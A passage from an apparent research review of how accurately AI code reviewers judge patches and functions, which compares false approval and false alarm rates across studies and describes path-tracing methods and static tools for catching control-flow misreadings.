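This makes it hard to predict how often Opus would approve wrong changes to a company's private code. The rate could be lower than on Django if memorization led to wrong approvals there, or higher if general familiarity with Django helped Opus interpret the surrounding code.

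### Were the patches really wrong?

The main objection to these results is that many of the approvals may have been reasonable, because 32 of the wrong patches failed a test that may demand more than the issue did. A model judged this, and it found a clear requirement in only six cases. Three other patches failed no test, but for each one the researchers had found an input that the official fix handled and the patch didn't.

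| Does the issue require the tested behaviour? | Wrong patches | Approved by Opus, low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear | 14 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| No | 32 | 24 | 17 | 17 |
| No failing test | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Without the 32 disputed patches, the experiment no longer shows that high effort is reliably more accurate than low for any of the three models, or that medium is as accurate as high. This is partly because the sample is smaller. Opus still approved fewer of the remaining 23 patches at high effort (8) than at low (13), but a difference that size could be chance.

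The objection is weaker against the finding that these reviewers approve many wrong changes. On the 23 remaining patches, the false approval rate ranged from 35 per cent for Opus at high effort to 74 per cent for Haiku at low effort. Only the six patches with a clear requirement suggest a much lower rate, since Opus at medium or high effort approved one of them. Six patches are too few to establish a lower rate, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for one in six runs from about 3 to 56 per cent.

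Relabeling the 32 patches as correct would also raise the reviewers' false alarm rates, because they rejected many of them. At high effort, Opus rejected 15 of the 32. If all 32 were correct, its false alarm rate would rise from 6 to 25 per cent, and much of its apparent improvement with effort would come from rejecting correct patches.

But a patch can be wrong even if the issue doesn't mention its defect. A maintainer might well want a crash on integer passwords fixed before merging, even if the issue never mentioned them. Also, only one model, Opus 5.5, judged the 32 patches, after completing its own reviews, and no person checked its judgments. The actual rate of false approvals could be well below the headline figures, but people would need to recheck these patches to find out.

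### Models that reject correct functions

*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) found that models also reject correct code. Jin and Chen gave three models more than 700 correct solutions to short Python exercises, each with a description of what the function should do, and asked whether the code met the requirement. The models had no tools. When asked only for a yes or no, GPT-4o approved 52.4 per cent of the correct solutions from HumanEval, a standard set of exercises. It approved 22.0 per cent when also asked for an explanation, and 11.0 per cent when asked for both an explanation and a fix. The HumanEval approval rates of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also fell with the longest prompt, but by no more than 11 percentage points.

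Because every solution in that study was correct, a model that approved everything would have scored 100 per cent. The follow-up, Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, added a buggy version of each function and tested five models, so it measures both kinds of error. These are the HumanEval results, with the false approval rate first and the false alarm rate second:

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
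|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% / 26.2% | 0% / 58.5% | 0% / 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% / 25.6% | 7.3% / 23.2% | 5.5% / 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% / 26.2% | 1.2% / 34.1% | 0.6% / 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% / 57.3% | 6.7% / 86.6% | 6.1% / 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 6.7% / 35.9% | 14.6% / 31.1% | 4.9% / 48.8% |

The longest prompt reduced false approvals for every model on HumanEval but increased false alarms, usually by much more. On MBPP, a larger set of exercises, GPT-4o rejected 451 correct functions instead of 184, while its false approvals fell from 19 to nearly none. For four of the five models, the plain yes-or-no question gave the highest Youden's J on HumanEval. GPT-4o's J fell from 0.71 to 0.27. These longer prompts mostly made the models more likely to reject code. In the Django experiment, by contrast, J rose with effort for every model, so more effort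 helped the reviewers tell right patches from wrong ones.

False approvals were much more common on QuixBugs, a set of 40 small algorithms with known bugs. Mistral approved 40 per cent of the buggy programs when asked for a verdict, with or without an explanation, and 27.5 per cent when also asked for a fix. For Gemini, the figures were 22.5 and 17.5 per cent. Llama approved 27.5 per cent when asked only for a verdict, 5 per cent when also asked for an explanation, and 30 per cent when also asked for a fix, so a more demanding prompt doesn't always make a model stricter. With only 40 programs, each one changes a rate by 2.5 percentage points.

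The absolute rates warrant some caution. Given a yes-or-no prompt on HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 47.6 per cent of the correct solutions in the 2025 study and 26.2 per cent in the 2026 one. Minor differences in prompt wording might explain some of the gap. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) found in *Bias in the Loop* that small changes to a prompt systematically shifted models' verdicts on code.

### What the models said was wrong

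Jin and Chen (2026) also examined whether a model that rejects buggy code correctly identifies the bug. For each buggy function that a model correctly rejected, they used GPT-4o to compare the model's explanation with the known bug. They broke down results by bug type only for these functions, so the study doesn't show which types of bug the models most often approved.

The explanations nearly always described the symptom correctly, such as a wrong output, but often misidentified the cause. They named the right type of bug 81 per cent of the time when logic was missing, but only 47 per cent of the time when an operator was wrong, such as a plus sign in place of a minus. When the bug was unnecessary logic, 55 per cent of the explanations named the wrong type. A developer can therefore fix the wrong thing even when the reviewer was right to reject the change.

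The most common reason for rejecting correct functions was a claimed logic error, at 48.2 per cent of 4,190 explanations. These explanations often didn't include an input that would make the code fail. Another 14.1 per cent relied on an invented requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

Models in this study also sometimes approved code while describing a defect in it. GPT-4o, used as a checker, found 147 answers in which Gemini's explanation contradicted its verdict, and in 88 per cent of them Gemini approved the code but described a defect. In most of GPT-4o's own contradictions, it rejected the code and then explained why the code was fine. Approvals like Gemini's resemble the Django approvals that named a defect, but they are harder to defend because Jin and Chen asked only whether the code met the requirement.

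### Giving reasons before or after the verdict

The order of the steps may explain why more reasoning helped in the Django experiment while asking for explanations hurt in Jin and Chen's. In the Django experiment, the models could reason, read code and run tests before giving a verdict. In Jin and Chen's longer prompts, the model gives its verdict first and explains it afterwards, so the explanation can't inform the verdict. The instructions can still influence it, because a model asked for a justification and a fix may take this as a hint that something is broken.

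Jin and Chen's 2025 study offers some support for this explanation. They tested two prompts that put the analysis first and didn't include a request for a fix. In the first, they told the model to list the specific requirements and then check the code against each one. In the second, they told it to summarise the intended behaviour and the code's actual behaviour, then compare the two. GPT-4o approved 72.0 per cent of the correct HumanEval solutions with the first prompt and 85.4 per cent with the second, up from 52.4 per cent with the yes-or-no prompt.

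The results on MBPP were less consistent. With the list of demands, GPT-4o approved 48.3 per cent of correct solutions there, down from 63.7 per cent. The new prompts may also have simply made the models more lenient, and testing that would require buggy code, which this study did not include.

### Why the error rates differ

In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) asked eight models from the GPT-4 era and earlier to judge Java and Python functions without tools. The best, GPT-4-turbo, approved half of the wrong functions. Jin and Chen also tested older models on short functions, which are simpler than patches to a large codebase, but neither the age of the models nor the size of the code is enough to explain why their models rejected too much.

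The source of the wrong code may matter more. HumanEval's buggy functions are correct solutions with a fault inserted. In Crupi and colleagues' study, the wrong functions were models' failed attempts at the task, which may look more convincing than a good solution with one operator changed. The Django patches should be harder still to judge, because the researchers chose only patches that had passed a set of tests.

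Models can also be too lenient when they judge text about code. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had models check feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high school students. The models correctly identified more than 96 per cent of the valid feedback but less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback.

Access to tools probably helps explain why the Django reviewers rejected so few correct patches. Of their 232 rejections, 216 included a reproduction, meaning a specific input with its output or a command the reviewer had run and its result, which is hard to produce for a bug that doesn't exist. Jin and Chen's models couldn't run anything, and false alarms fell sharply when the researchers added a filter that ran the code and the proposed fix. Still, coders judged that the Django reviewers demanded more than the issue required in 15 of their 27 false alarms, much as Jin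 and Chen's models invented requirements.

*When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers without tools on patches to real repositories. For each of 360 issues, the researchers took one agent-written patch that had passed the benchmark's tests and one that had failed. Four reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read the issue, the patch and some surrounding code, then estimated how likely the patch was to fail. The researchers combined each estimate with a score from another model and rejected the patch if the combined probability of failure was at least 50%.

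On the 200 issues held back for testing, the reported acceptance rates and losses imply that these systems approved 42 to 60 per cent of the failing patches and rejected 25 to 29 per cent of the passing ones. The false approval rates are similar to those in the Django experiment, although the models, repositories and labels were different. The labels here came from ordinary benchmark tests, so the unusually strict tests used for Django can't be the only reason that reviewers approve so many patches labeled as wrong. The false alarm rates were higher than in the Django experiment, which is consistent with the idea that tools prevent false alarms, but the studies differed in too many other ways to be sure.

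The rule for rejection also matters. If a false approval costs ten times as much as a false alarm, a reviewer should reject any patch with at least a one in eleven chance of being wrong:

```text
                     cost of a false alarm                     1
threshold = ----------------------------------------------- = ---- = 9.1%
            cost of a false alarm + cost of a false approval    11
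```

In a separate comparison, Kudum and colleagues put these costs and the threshold in the prompt and asked the reviewers for a probability and a decision. The reported probabilities differed by 14 to 17 percentage points on average from those for the same patches under a prompt that treated the two errors as equally costly, even though the costs should have changed only the decision. Some of that difference was ordinary variation between runs, and for DeepSeek the researchers couldn't rule out that all of it was.

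Under the strict rule, all four reviewers would have done better by rejecting every patch. GPT-5.5's reported loss implies that it still approved at least 27 per cent of the failing patches. Applying the threshold in code to the probabilities from the prompt that weighted both kinds of error equally reduced the losses, but the reviewers then approved at most 2.25 per cent of all patches. Their estimates weren't accurate enough to identify patches that were safe to approve under that rule.

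## How AI reviewers misread control flow and program behaviour

An AI reviewer that can see the faulty code can still misread it in at least five ways, each shown below with a short example. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as finding security flaws in C functions or predicting what a short program will return, so it is a better guide to which mistakes models make than to how often they make them in code review.

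### Assuming that a check covers every path

This invented C function returns an item from an array:

```c
1  int read_item(int *items, int count, int i, int trusted) {
2      if (!trusted) {
3          if (i < 0 || i >= count)
4              return -1;
5      }
6      return items[i];
7  }
```

When `trusted` is 1, the function skips from line 2 to the array access on line 6, bypassing the bounds check on line 3. The check therefore does not dominate the access, and a trusted call for item 50 of a ten-item array reads memory outside the array. A reviewer who sees the check just above the access may miss this and conclude that `i` is always within the array.

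Deleting the `trusted` condition would make the check dominate the access, but dominance isn't always enough. Suppose someone later adds a line between the two:

```c
    if (i < 0 || i >= count)
        return -1;
    i = i + offset;
    return items[i];
```

Every path to the access now passes through the check, but the check tests `i` before its value changes. A reviewer has to confirm both that the check runs before the access and that `i` doesn't change between them.

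### Missing an exit, or misjudging what it ends

In this invented Python function, a lock stops two transfers from running at the same time:

```python
def transfer(source, target, amount):
    lock.acquire()
    source.withdraw(amount)
    target.deposit(amount)
    lock.release()
```

If `withdraw` raises an exception because the account is short of money, Python leaves the function at that line and never releases the lock, so the next transfer waits forever. The function has a release to match its acquire, and nothing marks this early exit, so the reviewer has to know that `withdraw` can fail. Replacing the separate acquire and release with `with lock:` around the two middle lines would release the lock on every exit.

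A reviewer can also think that a `return` ends more than it does. Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, asked 14 models questions about C programs, such as whether a program ever calls a designated error function. Here is the core of one program, which starts by calling `f(4)`:

```c
void f(int n) {
    if (n < 3) return;
    n--;
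    f(n);
    reach_error();
}
```

The model Ministral 3 8B answered that the program never reaches the error. It was right that the recursion stops, but it lost track of what happens next:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| `f(4)` | reduces `n` to 3 and calls `f(3)` |
| `f(3)` | reduces `n` to 2 and calls `f(2)` |
| `f(2)` | returns at once |
| back in `f(3)` | continues to the next line and calls `reach_error()` |

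The `return` ends only the innermost call.

### Confusing "can" with "must"

A change is wrong if it fails on even one relevant input. To approve it, a reviewer needs reason to believe that no such input exists. Tracing one successful run shows only that the code works on that run's input.

Another program from the same study, slightly simplified, makes the difference clear. The question is whether the loop always ends:

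```c
unsigned int x = any_value();
while (x != 0) {
    x = x - 2;
}
```

If `x` starts at 4, it goes to 2 and then 0, and the loop ends. If it starts at 3, it goes to 1 and then wraps round to 4,294,967,295, because an unsigned integer can't be negative. Every value is odd, so `x` never reaches 0.

In the run that Bayer and colleagues analysed, models wrongly answered 136 times that a program always terminates. Claude Opus 4.7, which sorted the errors, attributed 66 of these to confusing "can terminate" with "must terminate". It found the same confusion in only 18 of the 933 errors on other questions, so the confusion may be largely specific to termination. Mistral Large 3 got the loop above wrong for a different reason: it identified the wraparound but claimed that the sequence would eventually reach zero.

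### Guessing from a function's name

An invented change adds a validation step before saving a user's profile:

```diff
 def save_profile(profile):
+    validate(profile)
     database.write(profile)
```

A reviewer would naturally assume that `validate` stops a bad profile from reaching the database. Its definition is in another file:

```python
def validate(profile):
    return "@" in profile.email
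```

The function returns `False` for a bad address, but `save_profile` ignores the result and saves the profile anyway. A familiar name can also belong to an unfamiliar function. For example, Django's date-formatting module defines its own `format()`, which hides Python's built-in one.

In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how much models depend on names and other surface features when they look for security flaws. They took 100 small test programs, removed comments and names that gave away the answer, and then made edits that did not change how the programs behaved, such as renaming variables and inserting code that never runs. A model got credit for finding a flaw only if it also explained the cause correctly. With a plain prompt, the average F1 of the ten models fell from 53.5 to 26.8 per cent. When the prompt named the type of flaw to look for, it fell from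 62.0 to 47.5 per cent.

The models relied on features unrelated to what the code does. But the rewriting combined several kinds of edit, so the results don't show how much of the drop came from changing names.

### Misjudging a library function

Here is an invented change that looks as though it only makes a default explicit:

```diff
 def read_numbers(line):
-    return [int(x) for x in line.split()]
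+    return [int(x) for x in line.split(" ")]
```

Python's `split()` treats any run of spaces as one separator when called with no argument. `split(" ")` splits at every space, so a line with two spaces between numbers produces an empty string, and `int("")` raises an exception. A test whose input has only single spaces between numbers would pass both before and after a change from `split()` to `split(" ")`.

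*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models on 427 short programs. The models had to predict what each program would do with 12 inputs, some ordinary, some at the limits of what the program allowed, and some invalid. They were right between 85 and 98 per cent of the time. One of the mistakes, made by Claude Sonnet 4, was about `split()`.

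The researchers sorted the errors in the models' reasoning into nine categories:

- wrong calculations
- wrong indexing
- control-flow errors
- skipped statements
- misread inputs
- misjudged built-in functions
- invented facts
- failing to check or follow the logic
- reporting a different answer from the one the model had worked out

Giving the models help from tools corrected 58 per cent of the failures caused by wrong calculations. A reviewer that can run code could settle the `split()` question in seconds, but only if it first flags the call for checking.

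A model can misjudge a library function and still reach the right verdict. In an example from Lu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified a C function as vulnerable, but it attributed the vulnerability to a call to `sprintf` and described a nearby call to `strncpy` as good practice. The real bug was the `strncpy` call, which could read past the end of a piece of memory. `strncpy` takes a maximum length, which can protect the memory it writes to without protecting the memory it reads from.

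GPT-5 judged that 30.3 per cent of the ten models' correct verdicts in the study's main test came with a wrong explanation. Counting correct verdicts therefore overstates how well a reviewer reads code.

### Which errors are most common?

Bayer and colleagues give the most detailed counts. They took 500 questions from a competition for software verification tools and the correct answers from its records. 100 questions cover each of five properties: memory safety, integer overflow, termination, reachability, and data races (conflicting accesses to the same memory by code running in parallel). The program violates the property in half of the questions. In the run they analysed, the 14 models missed 1,069 violations and raised 148 false alarms.

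These are the reasons for the missed violations, according to Opus 4.7:

| Reason | All properties | Reachability | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the case that triggers the violation | 474 (44%) | 88 (37%) | 9 (7%) |
| Saw the problem but dismissed it | 292 (27%) | 50 (21%) | 25 (18%) |
| Reasoned incorrectly | 207 (19%) | 79 (33%) | 36 (26%) |
| Confused "can" with "must" | 84 (8%) | 13 (5%) | 66 (49%) |
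| Gave only a superficial analysis | 12 (1%) | 11 (5%) | 0 |
| Total | 1,069 | 241 | 136 |

For reachability, models missed the relevant case about as often as they reasoned incorrectly. These two errors probably need different remedies. More careful tracing would help a model that follows the right path but makes a mistake, while a model that never considers the right input has to search for more cases.

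More than a quarter of the misses resemble the Django reviews that named a defect and approved the patch anyway. In one, Devstral 2 worked out that a program wrote 41 bytes into a 40-byte structure but called this acceptable because the extra byte was still on the stack.

The percentages mostly reflect misses by weak models. Judging by average accuracy, the five weakest models made nearly two thirds of the misses, while Opus 4.7 made about 20 of them. Opus also sorted the misses, including its own, and the researchers reviewed only some of the responses by hand.

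Opus 4.7 caught 92.0 per cent of all violations and 89.0 per cent of those involving reachability. Qwen3-Coder-30B caught 38.7 per cent of all violations. Most models did much worse on longer programs. Mistral Large 3 caught 50.2 per cent overall but only 12.5 per cent in programs of 101 to 400 lines. It also recognised 98.5 per cent of the correct programs of that length, which means it approved nearly every program it reviewed in that range. The longer programs may also have contained harder bugs, so length might not be the only cause.

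The models mostly answered without extended reasoning, which probably made them miss more violations. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-32B caught about 78 per cent of violations, up from 57 per cent, but the smaller Qwen3-8B didn't improve.

Training on records of how programs run helped Qwen3-8B. The researchers produced the records with symbolic execution, in which a tool follows a program's paths using unknowns instead of specific inputs and records the conditions for each path. They trained the model on 3,208 records, all from programs with proven bugs. With reasoning turned on, the trained model caught 67.3 per cent of violations, compared with 49.4 per cent for the original model without reasoning. Training on the same programs' source code made the model worse, so the improvement didn't come simply from seeing more code.

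The gain on reachability was small, from 54.5 to 60.0 per cent, and could have been due to chance. The trained model also recognised a smaller share of correct programs (78.0 per cent, down from 90.7), mainly because it often ran out of space before giving an answer.

### Two sets of categories from security research

Lu and colleagues used real security flaws from 114 public vulnerability records, with the code before and after each fix. Ten models reviewed each version under two prompts, which produced 4,560 answers. People examined 400 of these and identified 12 kinds of error, in four groups:

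| Group | Kinds of error |
|---|---|
| Focus | looking at the wrong code |
| Understanding the code | misreading data flow, control flow, logic within a function, or behaviour across functions |
| Reasoning | ignoring contrary evidence, mistaking a surface feature for the cause, starting from a false premise, contradicting itself |
| Generation | inventing facts, inferring too much from weak clues, repeating irrelevant generalities |

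GPT-5 then labelled the errors in all 2,846 answers with flawed reasoning, and could give each answer more than one label. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of the human coders (a kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Errors in understanding and reasoning were the most common for every model. For example, 109 of DeepSeek-V3's 456 answers ignored contrary evidence, such as an existing check, and 66 of Claude Sonnet 4's answers misread the logic within a function. Invented facts were less common, and Grok-4 had 21 cases.

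The errors often occurred together. A model might misread a branch, treat the misreading as fact, and base the rest of its argument on it. Counting each kind of error separately can therefore make one early misreading look like several independent problems.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, studied five small models, each with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters, that they had trained to detect security flaws in C and C++ functions. They use the term "semantic trap" for a model's tendency to recognise code that looks vulnerable without understanding what makes it so. Their analysis has eight categories of error:

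1. Control flow, including reachability, early returns and the order of operations
2. Library behaviour
3. Missing context
4. Data types and arithmetic
5. Misapplied definitions of a vulnerability
6. Concurrency and the lifetime of objects
7. Whether to trust an input
8. Invented code

Misapplied definitions were the most common type of error overall. These results deserve less weight than Lu and colleagues' because another model, Qwen3.5-plus, both devised the categories from a sample of 3,000 errors and sorted the errors into them. The labels are also unreliable. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that found more than half the labels in each of their source datasets to be accurate, but many could still be wrong, so some of the "errors" may have been correct answers.

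### Misreadings can cause false alarms too

Huang and colleagues give exact figures on control flow for only one setting. There, misreading control flow accounted for 32.0 per cent of false alarms but only 6.1 per cent of missed flaws. Misjudging library behaviour accounted for 17.7 per cent of false alarms and 5.2 per cent of missed flaws. This might suggest that reading errors have little to do with false approvals.

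Bayer and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, at least in absolute numbers. Incorrect reasoning caused 207 missed violations and only 73 false alarms, because these models rarely reported a problem, but it explained a larger share of the false alarms (49 per cent) than of the misses (19 per cent). The effect of a misreading seems to depend on the reviewer's existing bias, with more misreadings ending in false approvals when the reviewer tends to approve.

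Misreadings are also easier to recognise in false alarms than in missed bugs, because a model that reports a nonexistent bug usually has to describe how the bug happens, and the description exposes the mistake. When a model misses a bug, its review may contain almost nothing about the relevant code, as in the 106 silent approvals in the Django experiment.

### How far do these results apply to reviewing a diff?

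The percentages from the security studies probably don't carry over to code review. A vulnerability detector has to decide whether a function contains a security flaw, so it is wrong if it mistakes an ordinary bug for one. This was the most common mistake in Huang and colleagues' study, but it would matter much less in code review, where an ordinary bug is also a reason to reject a change. Misreading an early return, however, is the same mistake in both tasks.

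The closest thing to a diff in these studies is a function before and after a security fix. Lu and colleagues found that even Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 judged both versions correctly, with sound reasoning, in fewer than 30 per cent of pairs. Huang and colleagues trained some models on vulnerable functions and unrelated safe ones to give only a verdict. These models called at least 94 per cent of the fixed versions of vulnerable functions vulnerable.

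But the models judged one version at a time. A diff shows a reviewer which lines changed, so it should make it easier to notice what a fix does. It can also draw attention away from unchanged lines that now behave differently, such as the access check in the earlier cache example.

Predicting a program's output is easier than reviewing the program in one important respect, because the researcher supplies the input. If a model is given the cache function and told that Alice requests the report before Bob does, it would probably trace both requests correctly. A reviewer has to think of the second user without being told, which is harder. A model can therefore predict outputs accurately and still approve many wrong changes.

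All the models named in these four studies are older than Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest reviewer in the Django experiment, and some, such as GPT-3.5, are years out of date. Most had no tools. In a small additional test, Lu and colleagues let two coding agents search the repository for context. Claude Code reached an F1 score of 78.5 per cent for finding flaws and explaining them correctly, and Codex reached 81.4 per cent. Current reviewers with tools probably misread code less often than the older models did, but the Django experiment can't show how often they still do.

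## Checking which code paths are reached

A reviewer can catch a misreading of control flow by tracing the routes through the changed code instead of judging the changed lines on their own. The reviewer works out what can cause those lines to run, under which conditions, and which safeguards each route passes through.

### The procedure

The reviewer starts by stating what must always be true. In the cached-report example, where a new cache lookup returns a report before the access check runs, the rule is that nobody gets a report without passing an access check. The reviewer then:

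1. lists the entry points, which are the places where a request, a scheduled job or other code can start a run that leads to the changed lines
2. follows each one through its branches, loops, early returns and exceptions
3. notes which safeguards each route passes
4. looks for a route that skips the safeguard, and for an input that would take that route

Suppose two functions call `get_report`. One, `show_page`, handles web requests and has no access check of its own. The other, `email_report`, checks the user's access before calling `get_report`.

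| Caller | Situation in `get_report` | Access checks on the way | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `show_page` | report is in the cache | none | returns the report |
| `show_page` | not in the cache, user lacks access | the one in `get_report` | refuses |
| `show_page` | not in the cache, user has access | the one in `get_report` | returns the report |
| `email_report` | report is in the cache | the caller's own | returns the report |
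| `email_report` | not in the cache | the caller's own, then the one in `get_report` | returns the report |

The top row breaks the rule, but the reviewer still has to show that someone without access can reach that code path. The reviewer can use Alice and Bob's requests to show this, since hers fills the cache and his reads from it. If `email_report` were the only caller, no row would break the rule and the reviewer could approve the change.

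Exceptions add more paths through the function. If the cache server is down, `cache.get` might raise an error and end the function early. That exit returns no report, so it doesn't matter for this rule, but it would matter for a rule that reports must stay available when the cache fails.

Tracing code paths helps only if the reviewer checks them against the right rule. A reviewer who traces every path but looks only for stale data could still approve a change that introduces a leak.

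### Two uses of the same check

Reviewers can use path tracing to test a bug they already suspect. Take this invented function:

```python
1  def price(cost, with_tax):
2      total = None
3      if with_tax:
4          total = cost * 1.2
5      log_request(cost)
6      if with_tax:
7          return round(total)
8      return cost
```

An AI reviewer might report that line 7 can crash because `total` may still be `None`. For that to happen, `with_tax` would have to be false at line 3 and true at line 6, but nothing changes it in between. The path is infeasible (no input can trigger it), so the finding is a false alarm.

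Reviewers can also start from a safeguard and ask whether every path reaches it. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RepoAudit*, give an example from the Linux kernel, shortened here:

```c
ctx = damon_new_ctx();
if (!ctx)
    return -ENOMEM;
if (damon_select_ops(ctx, DAMON_OPS_PADDR))
    return -EINVAL;
target = damon_new_target();
if (!target) {
    damon_destroy_ctx(ctx);
    return -ENOMEM;
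}
```

The code allocates memory for `ctx` and should free it on every error path. It does so on the last one, but `return -EINVAL` exits without freeing anything. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the whole function, it overlooked that branch and missed the leak.

The two uses have opposite effects on a review. Testing suspected bugs can only remove findings, so it reduces false alarms and can turn a rejection into an approval, but it can't prevent a false approval. Checking that every path reaches a safeguard can add findings, so it can prevent false approvals but may also cause some false alarms.

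### When a finding needs a proven path

A team might try to reduce false alarms by telling its AI reviewer to report a bug only if it can prove a path from an entry point to the failure. The reviewer then approves the change by default whenever it can't complete the proof.

In the cached-report example, suppose `show_page` never mentions `get_report` by name and instead picks it from a table at run time, as in `handlers[kind](user, number)`. The reviewer notices that cache hits skip the access check and searches for callers of `get_report`. It finds only `email_report`, which checks access, so it can't prove that the leak is possible. It drops the correct finding, and the change passes with no findings.

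*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured both sides of this trade-off at the Chinese technology company Tencent. The study collected 433 warnings from the company's static analyser, a tool that looks for bugs without running the code. Developers and dedicated reviewers had found 105 of the warnings to be real bugs and 328 to be false alarms. Four language models then had to sort the warnings into these two groups. In one method, LLM4PFA, static analysis extracts the conditions along the suspected path, and the model has to work out whether the program can follow that path.

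| Model | Plain prompt: false alarms removed | Plain prompt: real bugs dismissed | LLM4PFA: false alarms removed | LLM4PFA: real bugs dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45% | 34% | 98% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26% | 17% | 94% | 12% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 52% | 38% | 98% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29% | 16% | 95% | 14% |

Checking paths did better than a plain prompt on both measures with every model. But a team that reads every warning would lose 13 to 26 of the 105 real bugs by adding this filter. None of the four versions kept 90 per cent of the real bugs, which Du and colleagues say is the minimum companies expect from a tool.

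The cases that every method got wrong came from long functions with many branches, which averaged 96 more lines and 21 more conditional statements than functions in the whole dataset. The results may be too optimistic for complicated code, especially since most of the warnings involved short fragments. Some of the researchers had helped create LLM4PFA. The study covers only three types of bug, mostly in C and C++.

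At Tencent, when a developer judges a warning to be false, another reviewer has to confirm that judgment, and unresolved warnings go to more senior staff. An AI reviewer could similarly sort suspected bugs into proven, disproven and unresolved, and send the unresolved ones to a person instead of dropping them.

### Tracing by reading

The simplest check is to have the model read the code and trace the paths itself. This needs no special tools and works even on code that doesn't compile. However, models are much better at recognising that a path doesn't exist than at finding one that does.

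Bayer and colleagues tested 14 models on whether C programs could reach a designated error function. The models were right 82.5 to 100 per cent of the time when the function was unreachable, but only 32.5 to 89 per cent when it was reachable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 99.5 and 67.5 per cent respectively. A reviewer with those rates that screened 100 false bug reports and 100 real ones would reject nearly all the false ones and about 32 of the real ones.

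The gap widened for programs of 101 to 400 lines, although there were few of them. Sonnet 4.5 found the path to the error in 42.5 per cent of cases where one existed, and the best model, DeepSeek V3.2, found it in 82.5 per cent. Current AI reviewers may do better, but if a model has only read the code, its report that it found no path is weak evidence that none exists.

### Tracing one function at a time

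Guo and colleagues tried to make reading more reliable by splitting it into small steps. Their system, RepoAudit, looks for three kinds of memory bug. To find places where a program uses a null pointer, for example, it works like this:

1. Simple pattern matching finds every place where the code creates a null value.
2. A language model reads the function containing that value, ignores irrelevant statements, and works out where the value can go along each feasible path.
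3. If the value leaves the function, the system looks up the functions that receive it and gives them to the model one at a time.
4. If the value reaches a place where it would cause a crash, the system assembles the whole path into a bug report.
5. Validators check the result. A parser confirms that the steps come in an order the program could follow, and the model looks for contradictory conditions along the path. If it finds a contradiction, the system discards the report.

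Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RepoAudit reported 40 real bugs and 11 false alarms in 15 projects, which averaged 251,000 lines of code. Without the validators, it reported the same 40 real bugs and 38 false alarms. (The paper's text gives 31, but its table and percentage increase both imply 38.) Checking paths therefore removed false alarms without losing any real bugs, possibly because the model had to find a contradiction to dismiss a report, so uncertainty alone would not be enough.

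The instruction to ignore irrelevant statements did more to prevent missed bugs. Without it, RepoAudit found 21 real bugs instead of 40 and raised 31 false alarms. The researchers attribute this to functions with many branches and loops, where the model missed some buggy paths and inferred others that did not exist.

In another comparison, Guo and colleagues gave the same model all the functions involved in each of the 40 bugs in a single prompt, along with worked examples. The model found 10 of the bugs. This comparison favours RepoAudit, because the 40 bugs were all ones that RepoAudit had already found.

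These experiments measured false alarms well, but they provide less evidence about false approvals. RepoAudit found all 21 bugs that earlier research had reported in these projects, but nobody knows how many others it missed. It also follows a value through at most four functions, so it can't find a bug that spans five. A later scan of other open-source projects found 185 new bugs, of which developers had confirmed 95 and fixed another 79, but the number of bugs it missed is also unknown.

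### Static tools

A static tool can do part of the tracing. A call graph lists which functions can call which others, so the reviewer can use it to find possible entry points. Some tools also work out path conditions, the facts that must hold for a run to take a given path. In the `price` example, the path to the supposed crash requires `with_tax` to be both false and true. A program called a solver can show that no input satisfies both conditions.

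A solver doesn't lose track of a long list of conditions, as a model might, but the tool has to describe the program correctly first. This is difficult with dynamic dispatch, where the target of a call is determined while the program runs, as in the lookup in the table of handlers. Some tools list every function the call might reach, which leads to false alarms. Others leave out targets they can't identify, which can remove a real entry point from the call graph.

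Another problem is the number of paths, which each independent `if` statement can double. Twenty in a row can produce more than a million paths, and a loop can add many more. Tools therefore stop after a certain time or number of steps, or they merge paths and lose some detail. Bayer and colleagues ran Soteria, the symbolic execution tool that produced their training records, on about a million C files and got about 34,000 usable records. Much of the loss came from time limits, restrictions on how many paths Soteria explores, and C code it couldn't parse, though some files had no control flow worth recording.

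No tool can remove these limits entirely, because reachability is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every program and every line. For example, a line placed directly after a call to an arbitrary program is reachable only if that program finishes, and no algorithm can determine this in every case. Tools can still answer many practical questions, but every tool will sometimes fail to answer or answer incorrectly.

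Many static analysers err on the side of reporting too much. When Du and colleagues included records they had left out of their dataset for lack of context, more than 90 per cent of the analyser's warnings at Tencent were false alarms. This makes the raw warnings a poor basis for blocking changes automatically.

Some tools also need a working build. Guo and colleagues couldn't build two of their 15 projects, and Meta's analyser Infer crashed on five more. On the other eight, Infer found seven real bugs and raised two false alarms. A reviewer that treated "no warnings from Infer" as a sign of safety would need to know whether Infer had actually checked the project.

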